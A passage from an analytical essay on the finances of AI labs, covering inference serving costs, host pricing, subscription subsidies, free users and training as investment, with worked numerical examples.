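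Merck is a closer match to an AI lab than Adobe is. A drug, like a model, costs a great deal to develop and little to supply, and many research projects fail. But patents keep direct copies of a drug off the market for years, while a lab has no such protection against a rival that trains an equally good model. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, approved in 2014, brought in 46 percent of the company's sales in 2024, and its main US patent protection lasts until 2028.

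An operating loss, on the other hand, can make a fast-growing company look worse than it is, because this year's research spending goes toward next year's products. Suppose revenue grows from 100 this year to 300 next year, the gross margin is 75 percent, and the company spends 150 this year on next year's product. It loses 75 this year before other expenses, but next year's gross profit of 225 will more than cover that research. If research spending also triples, to 450, next year's loss will be 225. Growth reduces the loss only if research spending grows more slowly than gross profit.

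Zhipu's accounts show this happening in part. Its revenue grew fivefold in a year while its research spending rose by a third, so research spending fell from 8.4 yuan to 2.2 yuan per yuan of revenue. Its operating loss still grew by 13 percent because gross profit had started from a low level. At its present gross margin, revenue would have to grow another eight and a half times to pay for the current research budget alone. Growth doesn't excuse the 2025 loss at SpaceX's AI business, because revenue rose by 22 percent that year while research spending more than quadrupled.

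### Amazon's early losses

Defenders of the labs often point out that Amazon also lost money for years. Its annual reports give these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Operating result | Loss per dollar of revenue | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 610 | −109 | $0.18 | +31 |
| 1999 | 1,640 | −606 | $0.37 | −91 |
| 2000 | 2,762 | −864 | $0.31 | −130 |
| 2001 | 3,122 | −412 | $0.13 | −120 |
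| 2002 | 3,933 | +64 | – | +174 |

Amazon's early losses were small by the standards of AI companies. Its operating losses over the first four years in the table add up to about $2 billion, or a little under $4 billion in today's money. OpenAI lost more than five times that amount in 2025 alone. OpenAI also has more revenue than Amazon had then, so losses per dollar of revenue are a fairer comparison. Amazon lost 37 cents per dollar of revenue in its worst year, while OpenAI lost $1.60 in 2025. Anthropic lost 3 cents per dollar in the third quarter of 2026, much less than Amazon did in its early years, so the comparison with Amazon supports Anthropic far better than it supports OpenAI.

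Amazon's operating losses from 1999 to 2001 came to almost $1.9 billion, but its operations used only about $340 million in cash. About $1.1 billion of the losses came from writing down companies it had bought and from similar charges, which took no cash in those years. Amazon also collected money from shoppers at once and paid its suppliers weeks later, so growing sales brought in cash early.

Amazon reported a gross margin of 24 percent for 2000, but it recorded the cost of running warehouses and handling orders on a separate line, outside cost of sales. Including that expense lowers the margin to about 9 percent, so Amazon still earned a gross profit on what it sold. It openly disclosed this classification, which raised its reported gross margin.

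Amazon wasted some of the money it raised on stakes in other internet retailers, including Pets.com, which closed in 2000. People remember Amazon as the example because it survived. The online grocer Webvan built expensive warehouses in the same years and went bankrupt in 2001.

Amazon made its first annual net profit in 2003 and later reported net losses in 2012 and 2014, each well under 1 percent of revenue. It did not go on losing large sums for another decade after the 1990s, as people sometimes suppose. Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that now earns much of its profit, opened in 2006, so the losses of the 1990s did not come from building it.

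Amazon's early losses paid for warehouses, software and a large customer base, all of which lasted. Between 1999 and 2001 the company spent about $470 million on equipment and other fixed assets. In 2002 it spent only $39 million, yet revenue rose by 26 percent and it made an operating profit. An AI lab that cut its training budget as sharply would also report better results at first, but its model would soon be older than those its competitors were selling.

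## Estimates of what it costs to serve a model

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes what it spends to answer a request, so outsiders work it out from the hardware. They divide the hourly price of the chips by the number of tokens those chips process in an hour:

**Cost per million tokens = hourly price of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens served per hour**

Suppose a server has eight chips that cost $3 an hour each, or $24 an hour in total. At full load it can process 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour, but customers use only half of that capacity. The server then processes 18 million tokens an hour at a cost of about $1.33 per million.

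SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures how fast chips serve real open-weight models. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reported that each Nvidia B300 chip serving Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, processed 6,083 tokens a second while each user received 50. The retail rent for a B300 was $3 an hour, the same as in the invented example.

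| | Illustrative server | Kimi K3 on eight B300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly price | $24 | $24 |
| Tokens per second at full load | 10,000 | 48,664 |
| Tokens per hour at full load | 36 million | 175 million |
| Cost per million tokens at full load | $0.67 | $0.14 |
| **Cost per million tokens at half load** | **$1.33** | **$0.27** |

At $2.26 an hour, SemiAnalysis's price for the largest cloud companies, the full-load cost of Kimi K3 falls to 10 cents.

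These costs are per million tokens of every kind, and most of those tokens are input. The test replays 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). At each step, an agent sends the model a long history of its work and gets a short answer back. When the test was run on another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

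With that mix, a million output tokens come with about 213 million input tokens, and processing all of them costs about $29 at full load. The most common price for Kimi K3's output is $15 per million tokens, according to OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page, which lists the companies hosting the model. Customers also pay for the input, so the gap between $29 and $15 doesn't show that hosts lose money.

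### What changes the cost

The largest saving comes from serving many users together. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. It can use one reading for a whole batch of users. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, starts with a simple case:

**Chip-seconds per token = the larger of**

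- **size of the parameters in bytes ÷ (users in the batch × memory speed)**
- **2 × number of parameters ÷ arithmetic speed**

An Nvidia H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. Each reading produces one token per user, so a single user gets 47 tokens a second. At $2 an hour for the chip, those tokens cost almost $12 per million. With 100 users in the batch, each still gets 47 tokens a second, but the cost falls to 12 cents per million. Adding users stops lowering the cost at around 300, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

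Real costs are higher because chips rarely reach their rated speed and large models run on several chips that must exchange data. Erdil's full model includes these delays and searches for the best number of chips and users. It puts the cost of serving Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, at 27 cents per million output tokens.

Faster answers cost more because the chips serve fewer users at once. SemiAnalysis measured Kimi K3 on the B300 at 8 cents per million tokens when each user received 30 tokens a second, and at 31 cents when each received 200. Two estimates for the same model and chip can differ nearly fourfold just because they assume different speeds.

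Reading input is cheaper than writing output because a model can process thousands of input tokens in parallel but must generate output tokens one at a time. Input is cheaper still when the host can reuse stored calculations. If a coding agent sends the same 95,000 tokens it sent a minute ago plus 5,000 new ones, the host only has to process the new ones. At Kimi K3's most common prices, $3 per million tokens for new input and 30 cents for stored input, the customer pays about 4 cents for that input instead of 30.

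Long conversations also raise the cost. The chip has to keep these stored calculations in memory for each user and read them for every new token. Users can share the model's parameters but usually not their conversation histories, so long histories leave room for fewer users in a batch. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a later study calibrated against InferenceX, estimates how many output tokens a second the world's AI chips could have produced at the end of 2025 with a model like Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of K3. The estimate ranges from 500 million to 20 billion, depending on the length of the requests.

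Larger models usually cost more to serve, but the total number of parameters is a poor guide to how much more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Using fewer parameters reduces the computation, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. If it barely fits, the chips can't serve many users at once. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of Kimi K3 at $4.85 per million tokens on the H200, an older Nvidia chip that could handle only about one user at a time, and at 9 to 21 cents on AMD's newer MI355X.

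New chips and software can change an estimate within weeks. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that three software techniques together raised a B300's output on one test from about 1,000 to about 14,000 tokens a second. It also reports that Nvidia's best GB300 systems process at least 17 times as many tokens per chip as the H100, although each chip costs only about 70 percent more to own and run. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* put the cost on the GB300 at 8 cents per million tokens in August, and its *Agentic Inference Costs* put it at 3.8 cents in September. A November update found that costs had fallen by 21 to 81 percent over one or two months for ten of the eleven combinations of model and chip it compared.

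The rental price of a one-year H100 contract, however, rose 40 percent between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to Nishball and colleagues. This offset only a small part of the gain for companies that could switch to newer chips and software, but it raised costs for anyone still serving models on H100s.

Finally, a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and it pays for them even when demand is low. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published figures for one day in February 2025, translated in *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). It used 278 eight-chip servers at the peak but an average of about 227, because it moved spare servers to research and training when demand fell. If it had kept all 278 for customers around the clock, serving would have cost 23 percent more. A host that trains no models of its own has fewer uses for idle chips.

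### DeepSeek's theoretical margin

DeepSeek has published both its token counts and its hardware use, which labs rarely do. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, and that 56.3 percent of the input came from storage. DeepSeek calculated what it would have earned if it had charged the price of R1, its more expensive model, for every token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists the prices, so readers can easily reproduce the result.

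| | Tokens (billions) | Price per million | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,100 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| **Theoretical revenue** | **776** | | **about $562,000** |
| Chips, at $2 an hour each | | | −$87,072 |
| **Theoretical profit** | | | **about $475,000** |

DeepSeek described this as a margin of 545 percent, which is profit divided by cost. Other companies calculate margins by dividing profit by revenue, which gives 84.5 percent for DeepSeek.

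DeepSeek's real margin was lower. The $87,072 chip cost covers every user, but DeepSeek's website and app were free, so many of the tokens brought in no revenue. It also charged less for V3, its other model, and gave discounts at night. DeepSeek said only that its actual revenue was substantially below the theoretical amount. If it collected half that amount, its serving margin including free users was 69 percent. It would have covered the cost of its chips with 15.5 percent of the theoretical revenue.

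The $2 hourly rate was also an assumption. At $4, the theoretical margin would fall from 84.5 to 69 percent. The calculation leaves out the costs of staff, research and training.

The disclosure is more useful as a check on engineering estimates. Dividing the whole day's chip cost by the output gives 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the input. Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which also priced chips at $2 an hour, was $1.10. He assumed a different chip and a fast service, with 116 tokens a second for each user, which would explain at least part of the gap. In this case an outside estimate overstated the cost of a real service, but only by about a factor of two.

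### What independent hosts charge

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. A host that does this didn't pay to train the model, so its price mainly has to cover the cost of serving it. If many hosts compete and none sells at a loss, serving the model costs them no more than they charge.

OpenRouter listed 20 hosts for Kimi K3 in November 2026. According to ModelCompare, two large ones, Together AI and Fireworks AI, charge the same as the model's developer, Moonshot, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. They seem to have copied Moonshot's price, so their list prices are a very loose ceiling on the cost of serving the model. Some hosts charge far less for input, and most input is read from a cache and billed at a discount. The average price customers paid, weighted by each host's share of tokens, was about 45 cents per million input tokens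 and about $14.70 per million output tokens.

To compare these prices with the benchmark, we can assume 200 input tokens for every output token, which is close to the median mix above. The average host receives about 52 cents per million tokens of all kinds. The cheapest host, which also has the largest share of traffic, receives about 19 cents.

Both amounts are above the 14 cents it costs to serve Kimi K3 on fully busy B300 chips rented at retail prices, but no host is fully busy all day. The average host covers its chip costs if it runs at about 27 percent of capacity, while the cheapest needs 73 percent. The cheapest host could be losing money, or it could have better hardware than the comparison assumes. At the September cost on the GB300, which is based on large cloud companies' prices for the chip, the cheapest host would need to run at only 20 percent of capacity.

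This comparison matters because hosts, like labs, can use investors' money to sell below cost. DeepInfra, which sells Kimi K3 for slightly less than Moonshot, has announced a $107 million funding round. If twenty companies all lost money on each token, the market price would not be an upper limit on the cost of serving the model. The benchmark makes such losses unlikely for the average host, because it relies on measured speeds and chip prices rather than on what hosts charge. Nishball and colleagues also report that margins at Fireworks and Baseten, another host, were widening in the spring. But the comparison leaves out hosts' staff and other overheads, and a host would have higher costs if its customers reused less of their input than the benchmark's agents do.

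### From open models to Claude

Nobody outside Anthropic can run its models on a test server, and they may be larger than the open-weight ones. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which they estimate are in the same size range. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. Even if the estimate is right, Kimi K3 and Anthropic's models may use different numbers of parameters for each token.

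The price is easier to establish. Claude Opus 4.7 had list prices of $5 per million input tokens, 50 cents per million stored input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis's staff sent about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90 percent of the input was stored. Nishball and colleagues estimate that this usage cost the customer an average of 99 cents per million tokens. The list prices give almost exactly that figure if 91 percent of the input was stored. The average host of Kimi K3 would have charged about half as much for the same mix.

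Anthropic would therefore break even on this kind of work if Opus 4.7 cost about twice as much to serve as the average host charges for Kimi K3. That is more than three and a half times the benchmark cost of 27 cents at half load.

The gap between price and estimated serving cost is even wider for Fable 5.1, a close relative of the model that Quilici and colleagues compare with Kimi K3. According to Sacra, its list prices per million tokens are $10 for input and $50 for output. If stored input is priced at a tenth of new input, as it was for Opus, the same mix of tokens sells for about $1.97 per million. At that price, Fable 5.1 would lose money only if it cost more than about seven times the half-load figure for Kimi K3 to serve.

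These comparisons have two weaknesses. Anthropic runs many of its models on chips from Google and Amazon, but the August benchmark covered only Nvidia and AMD. The average price also depends heavily on how much stored input customers reuse. If a customer reused none, the same mix of tokens on Opus would have sold for about $5.07 per million, but the chips would have had to do far more work, so the 27-cent cost would no longer apply.

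SemiAnalysis also estimates the finances of whole companies. It says it builds these estimates up by product, subscription tier and type of customer (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at more than 70 percent, up from 38 percent when its run rate was $9 billion. They attribute most of the increase to newer chips and better software. The direction of the change fits the benchmark results, but the details of the calculation are behind a paywall, and SemiAnalysis sells its estimates to investors.

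### How the estimates fit company accounts

The upper limit from Anthropic's accounts, 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, offers a check that doesn't depend on SemiAnalysis. If the Opus work described above was typical of what Anthropic sold, each way of estimating gives a cost per million tokens:

| Basis | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on B300 chips at $3 an hour, between full and half load | $0.14–0.27 |
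| SemiAnalysis's inference margin for Anthropic, above 70% | under $0.30 |
| All of Anthropic's compute, including training and free users | $0.48 at most |
| **Price paid by the customer** | **$0.99** |

The estimates are consistent with the accounts, but much lower estimates would be too. The first two rows come from the same firm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If suppliers rent chips to Anthropic below their own cost, the last two costs in the table are too low.

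Zhipu's accounts are a reason to be careful with high theoretical margins. Its GLM models are open-weight, and in the InferenceX benchmark they cost around 3 cents per million tokens to run in November. Yet Zhipu kept only 24.6 percent of its API revenue after the cost of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with DeepSeek's theoretical 84.5 percent. Low prices, idle chips, older hardware or untuned software could explain the difference. The benchmark measures a well-run server at full load, whereas cost of revenue also includes any time the company paid for chips that were doing less than that.

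## Subscriptions and free plans

The case that AI companies sell below cost is much stronger for flat-fee subscriptions than for tokens. A subscriber pays the same fee whether they ask one question a day or run several coding agents all night, and a free user pays nothing.

### Why a flat fee can lose money

People who chat with a model can use only as many tokens as they have time to type and read. Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a message with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs just under 2 cents, so twenty such messages on each of twenty working days cost about $7 a month.

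A coding agent sends requests without waiting for anyone to read its answers, and each request includes a long history of earlier work. The median request in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions would cost about 7 cents on Opus 5.5 if 91 percent of the input is stored and billed at a tenth of the normal price. An agent making one request every ten seconds for four hours a day would use about $2,100 worth of tokens over the same twenty days.

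Subscriptions have become steadily more expensive to serve because token use has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. Expensive plans also attract the heaviest users, since someone who expects to use little has no reason to pay $200 a month.

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because people used it much more than expected, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*. He gave no figure and didn't explain which costs he was counting. The plan was only a month old, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on AI agents, losing money on $200 per month* found an early loss unsurprising. Still, Altman had access to the company's costs,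 and he made the statement before coding agents were in wide use.

### How much use the plans allow

Several outsiders have since measured how many tokens a plan provides and priced them at API rates. Their figures differ partly because some show the most a plan allows and others show what one person used.

The best-known early figures come from a Forbes report on the coding start-up Cursor, relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. Cursor's internal analysis found that a subscriber on Anthropic's $200 plan could use up to $2,000 of compute a month in 2025. An unnamed person who had seen other analyses put the figure at about $5,000 by early 2026.

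Alex Dobrushskiy published a repeatable method for measuring what a Claude Max plan's weekly limit is worth at API prices. His program Botfarm sends coding tasks to Claude Code, and Botfarm's *The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)* describes how he recorded the API price of 80 tasks and the percentage of the weekly limit they used. If tasks worth $50 use a tenth of the limit, the whole limit is worth $500. Botfarm took a reading about once a minute, on the $100 plan from February 22 to 27, 2026, and on the $200 plan from February 28. In *What a Claude Max weekly limit is actually worth (in API dollars)*, Dobrushskiy put the weekly limit at about $523 for the $100 plan and $1,100 for the $200 plan, though the second figure is based on only a few days of use.

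In June 2026, SemiAnalysis ran the largest test. It bought one of each Anthropic and OpenAI plan and ran long coding tasks until it reached the weekly limits, according to *The Subsidized AGI Economy* (Cuofano, 2026). In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison (2026), who calls himself a moderately heavy user, added up his ordinary use over the 30 days to late May.

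| Source and date | Plan | Monthly use at API prices | Multiple of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's analysis, 2025 | Claude, $200 | up to $2,000 | 10 |
| Unnamed person, early 2026 | Claude, $200 | about $5,000 | 25 |
| Dobrushskiy, February 2026 | Claude, $100 | about $2,270 | 23 |
| Dobrushskiy, February–March 2026 | Claude, $200 | about $4,770 | 24 |
| Willison, May 2026 (actual use) | Claude, $100 | $1,200 | 12 |
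| Willison, May 2026 (actual use) | ChatGPT, $100 | $980 | 10 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | Claude, $200 | about $8,000 | 40 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | ChatGPT, $200 | about $14,000 | 70 |

The value of the $200 Claude plan seems to have risen by two thirds between March and June. Anthropic raised its usage limits in May, and higher API prices may also have contributed. Willison calculates that Opus 4.7, released in April, cost about 1.4 times as much as its predecessor because it splits the same text into more tokens.

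### List price is not cost

All these amounts are what a developer would have paid for the same tokens through the API. People often repeat them as if they were the lab's own costs. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, for example, refers to around $14,000 "of compute", although it explains that this is the API price.

Suppose a subscriber pays $200 and uses tokens with a list price of $1,000. The result depends on what it costs the lab to serve those tokens:

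| Serving cost as a share of list price | Cost to the lab | Left from the $200 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $150 | $50 |
| 20% | $200 | $0 |
| 40% | $400 | −$200 |

The break-even share is the fee divided by the list price of the tokens, here 20 percent. Someone who treats list price as cost would report an $800 loss in all three cases.

A change in API prices can also change the apparent subsidy, even when the lab's costs stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 percent less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and 60 percent less for stored input, according to *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026). If a subscriber used the same number of tokens on the new model, their usage would be worth at least 20 percent less at API prices.

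In *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user*, the software developer Martin Alderson applied this correction to the $5,000 figure. Independent hosts charged about a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6 for open-weight models that he thought were comparable. He therefore estimated that each of the heaviest users cost Anthropic about $500 a month, for a loss of $300. The estimate depends on his guess about the size of Opus.

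But even after the correction, Anthropic and OpenAI sell tokens far below cost to subscribers who use everything their plan allows. SemiAnalysis assumed a 75 percent margin on API sales, which means that serving costs 25 percent of list price. At that rate, a subscriber who reaches every limit costs Anthropic $2,000 a month and OpenAI $3,500, but pays only $200. At Alderson's 10 percent, the costs are still $800 and $1,400. Anthropic would have to serve tokens for 2.5 percent of list price to break even on these subscribers, and OpenAI for 1.4 percent.

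The blog DSHR (2026) puts the subsidy at "up to 40 times" at Anthropic and 70 at OpenAI, assuming that API prices are not subsidized. These figures are correct as upper limits, which would apply only if the labs just broke even on API sales. If serving costs are 25 percent of API prices, the multiples fall to 10 and 17.5. DSHR also applies the multiples to "enterprise customers", but by then both labs' enterprise plans charged API prices for use.

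### Light and heavy users together

At a serving cost of 25 percent, the $200 Claude plan breaks even when a subscriber uses 10 percent of the June limit, and the ChatGPT plan breaks even at about 6 percent.

The result for a whole plan therefore depends on the mix. Here are 100 invented subscribers to a $200 plan, again with a serving cost of 25 percent:

| Subscribers | List price of tokens used by each | Total fees | Total serving cost | Left |
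|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 light users | $200 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| 35 regular users | $1,000 | $7,000 | $8,750 | −$1,750 |
| 5 users at the limit | $8,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | −$9,000 |
| **All 100** | | **$20,000** | **$21,750** | **−$1,750** |

Five people account for almost half the cost and cancel out everything the lab earns on the 60 light users. If the lab halves the limit, those five cost $5,000 and the plan makes $3,250. If five of the light users instead start running agents all day, the loss grows to $11,500. Small errors in the serving cost also matter, because at 20 percent of list price the lab would make $2,600 on the original group.

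No lab publishes the real distribution of use among subscribers, but Alderson cites Anthropic data that put average Claude Code use at about $6 a day at API prices, with 90 percent of developers below $12. The average comes to $180 over 30 days, which would cost $45 to serve if serving costs 25 percent of the API price. Anthropic would make money on a subscriber with that level of use at $100 a month and lose money at $20. However, the average predates the big increase in agent use in 2026, and it may not describe subscribers.

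Newer figures come from business customers who pay for what they use. Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Huxiu adds that the top 5 percent of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much in the third quarter, which would be up to $1,500 a month. If serving users costs 25 percent of list price, the average user who doesn't write code would cost at most $19 a month, just under the $20 price of the cheapest paid plan. A Claude Code user in the top 5 percent would cost up to $375, well above the price of a $200 plan. Subscribers who pay a flat fee may use more than either group, because additional tokens cost them nothing.

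The evidence supports a loss on very heavy users, but it is uncertain whether the average subscriber is profitable. Alderson believes so, and that is likely under his assumption of 10 percent. But he also says that he uses about half of his weekly limit and that Anthropic roughly breaks even at that level, while by his own figures that usage would cost $250 against a fee of $200. Using half of the higher limit measured in June would cost $400.

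### How the labs changed their plans

In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to the ones that reset every five hours, and said they would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. In the invented group above, limiting that share of people was enough to turn a loss into a profit.

According to Anthropic's help pages, individual subscribers who reach a limit can also continue at standard API rates, and the higher-priced Max and Ultra plans have a separate weekly limit for Fable, one of the company's most expensive models. Verified Ultra subscribers have no five-hour limit. A very heavy user now has to stop, move to a more expensive plan or pay by the token.

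Businesses saw a bigger change. Anthropic used to sell seats for $40 or $200 a month, with usage included. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* explains that this worked only while most people used a small part of what they had paid for, and that it stopped working once scripts and agents could use the seats too. The new contracts charge a low seat fee ($20, according to Sacra) plus API prices for all usage. An Anthropic spokesperson dated the change to November 2025, but many customers learned of it only when they renewed.

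OpenAI followed in April 2026, when it began to measure use of its coding agent, Codex, in tokens instead of messages. It extended this to existing enterprise customers three weeks later. As far as Willison could tell, the new rates matched API prices exactly. Large customers can still negotiate. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI offers Californian public agencies half off their usage and charges them no seat fee. If serving those tokens costs 25 percent of list price, OpenAI would still make money on them at half price.

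These changes moved the risk of heavy use from the labs to their business customers. The labs still bear that risk mostly on flat-fee plans for individuals and small teams.

### What limits reveal

A usage limit caps the loss on any one subscriber and shows that additional use costs the lab something. People often read it as proof that the plan loses money, but it doesn't show whether the average subscriber pays enough to cover their use. Assuming that serving tokens costs 25 percent of their price, Anthropic would have had to cap the $200 plan at $800 worth of tokens a month to make every subscriber profitable. SemiAnalysis got ten times that amount.

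A lab also needs limits when it is short of chips, even if every token is profitable. Anthropic reserves the right to restrict use "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". The five-hour limit suits this purpose because it spreads a subscriber's work over the week, which reduces demand at the busiest times. Serving the same tokens at night, on chips that would otherwise be idle, costs very little extra.

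In May 2026, Anthropic raised the limits for Claude Code when it rented SpaceX's data centers, and gave the new capacity as the reason. This is the clearest evidence that capacity matters. If Anthropic had been losing money on most subscribers and mainly wanted to reduce that loss, getting more chips would have given it little reason to offer them more tokens. In the third quarter it was short of capacity again, so it bought a lot of expensive short-term compute.

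List price matters during a shortage of chips. If every chip is busy, tokens that go to a subscriber could have been sold to a developer at the API list price. A subscriber who uses $8,000 worth of tokens at that price may then cost the lab up to $8,000 in lost sales. That is a good reason to tighten limits, but the lab hasn't spent $8,000, and the lost sales don't appear as a loss in its accounts.

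### How much plan losses could matter to Anthropic

Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. If serving subscribers cost $1.50 for every dollar of fees, Anthropic would have lost about $3.5 billion on them, or 10 percent of its total revenue. At a serving margin of 75 percent, it would have kept $19.7 billion of the $26.3 billion from customers who pay by use, more than five times that loss.

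The company's total compute bill of $18.8 billion also rules out the most extreme claims. If the average subscriber had cost 40 times the fee, the compute for subscriptions alone would have cost $276 billion.

A tighter limit on the possible loss requires some assumptions. If Anthropic earned a 75 percent margin on customers who pay by use, they accounted for $6.6 billion of the compute bill, which leaves $12.2 billion for subscribers, free users and training. In 2025 Anthropic spent roughly $4.7 billion on compute other than inference, or $3.5 billion per nine months. If that spending didn't grow, subscribers and free users together could have cost $8.7 billion, which is $1.8 billion more than subscribers paid. If it doubled, they cost $5.2 billion, and subscriptions made money even after covering free users. If the margin on use-based sales was 85 percent instead, those sales account for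 less of the bill, and the largest possible loss rises to about $4.5 billion.

Subscriptions may therefore have lost money as a group, but probably not enough to make Anthropic's service as a whole unprofitable. The 21 percent may also exclude some revenue from subscribers, because those who continue after reaching a limit pay by use at API rates.

OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable split. It reportedly spent $4.5 billion on inference for all paying users in 2025, so its subscriptions could have lost money as a group that year only if they brought in less than that. Willison's impression is that OpenAI earned more from subscriptions than from its API in those years, which makes a loss unlikely. The 2025 figures don't reflect the growth in heavy agent use since then.

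### Free users and advertising

Free users are the only group that labs certainly serve at a price below cost. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and Huxiu reports that paying users passed 100 million in early December. That leaves about 1.1 billion who pay nothing.

Each free user costs OpenAI little. The company's February forecast for 2026 implied spending of about $4.8 billion on inference for free users. With an average of roughly a billion free users, that is about 40 cents per user per month. The forecast could be too low, as the one for 2025 was.

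Advertising now pays for part of the cost of free use. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, and ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. At $2 billion a year, ads would cover about 40 percent of the forecast cost of free use. Actual revenue for 2026 will be much lower. If the rate rose steadily between the published figures, the year's total would be somewhat under $1 billion, or less than a fifth of the cost. Some of that revenue comes from Go, a cheap paid plan that also carries ads.

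Free use can also pay for itself by turning free users into subscribers. In February ChatGPT had 50 million paying consumers, or 5.6 percent of its weekly users. By December the share was about 8 percent, although the later count may include people whose employers pay. If paying users grew by 50 million in those ten months and free use cost $4 billion, OpenAI would have spent $80 on free inference for each paying user it added. At the 69 percent compute margin its forecast implies, a $20 monthly subscription would earn that back in about six months and a $10 one in about a year.

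That would be a reasonable price for marketing, but the calculation is generous to OpenAI. Some of those people would have subscribed without a free version, and the cost per new subscriber doubles if half of the increase came from counting business users. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out advertising revenue and new subscribers who replaced those who left.

Whether free use is marketing or a loss depends on what would happen if a lab stopped offering it. OpenAI would save the inference cost but lose its advertising revenue and many future subscribers. Anthropic would save less, because free use made up only about a fifth of its inference spending in 2025. But it has no advertising revenue, so its free users are worth the expense only if they become paying customers or bring in others.

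Most of OpenAI's losses would remain even if its advertising were very successful. At the Cyber Monday rate, ads bring in $750 million a quarter, while Landymore reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. At the forecast rate, inference for free users cost about $1.2 billion that quarter, so most of the loss had other causes.

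## Whether training is an investment or a running cost

In 2025, the latest year with audited accounts, OpenAI's research spending of $19.2 billion was almost as large as its operating loss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can make losses like this every year even though each of its models is profitable. In his example, as reported by The Decoder, a model trained in 2023 for $100 million brings in $200 million in 2024. That same year the company spends $1 billion training the next model, so it loses $800 million.

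His example leaves out the cost of serving customers. If serving took half of the revenue, the model would only just earn back its training cost. Suppose instead that model A costs 100 to train, and the next year it earns 300 and costs 100 to serve. It makes a profit of 100 over its life. But that same year the company also spends 300 on training model B, so it takes in 300, spends 400 and loses 100.

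Whether B was a good investment depends on what it earns the year after:

| | Model A | Model B, strong sales | Model B, weak sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −100 | −300 | −300 |
| Revenue | 300 | 900 | 400 |
| Serving cost | −100 | −300 | −133 |
| **Profit over the model's life** | **100** | **300** | **−33** |

In both cases, the company reports a loss of 100 in the year it trains B. Amodei's argument explains how a healthy lab can lose money, but the loss is not evidence that the lab is healthy.

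### What the argument depends on

Revenue has to grow as training costs rise. When serving takes a third of revenue, a model breaks even once its revenue reaches 1.5 times its training cost. Model A's revenue was three times its training cost. Model B cost three times as much to train as Model A, so it needs revenue of 450 to break even, 50% more than Model A brought in.

A model also has to sell for long enough to earn back its training cost. With the weak sales in the table, B would need about thirteen and a half months, so it would lose money if customers moved on after twelve.

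Even if every model does as well as A, the company makes a profit only once training costs grow more slowly. A brought in 200, after serving costs, for each 100 spent on training, so the company breaks even in a year when the next model costs twice as much as the last one. It loses money if the next model costs three times as much, and earns a healthy profit if the cost stays the same.

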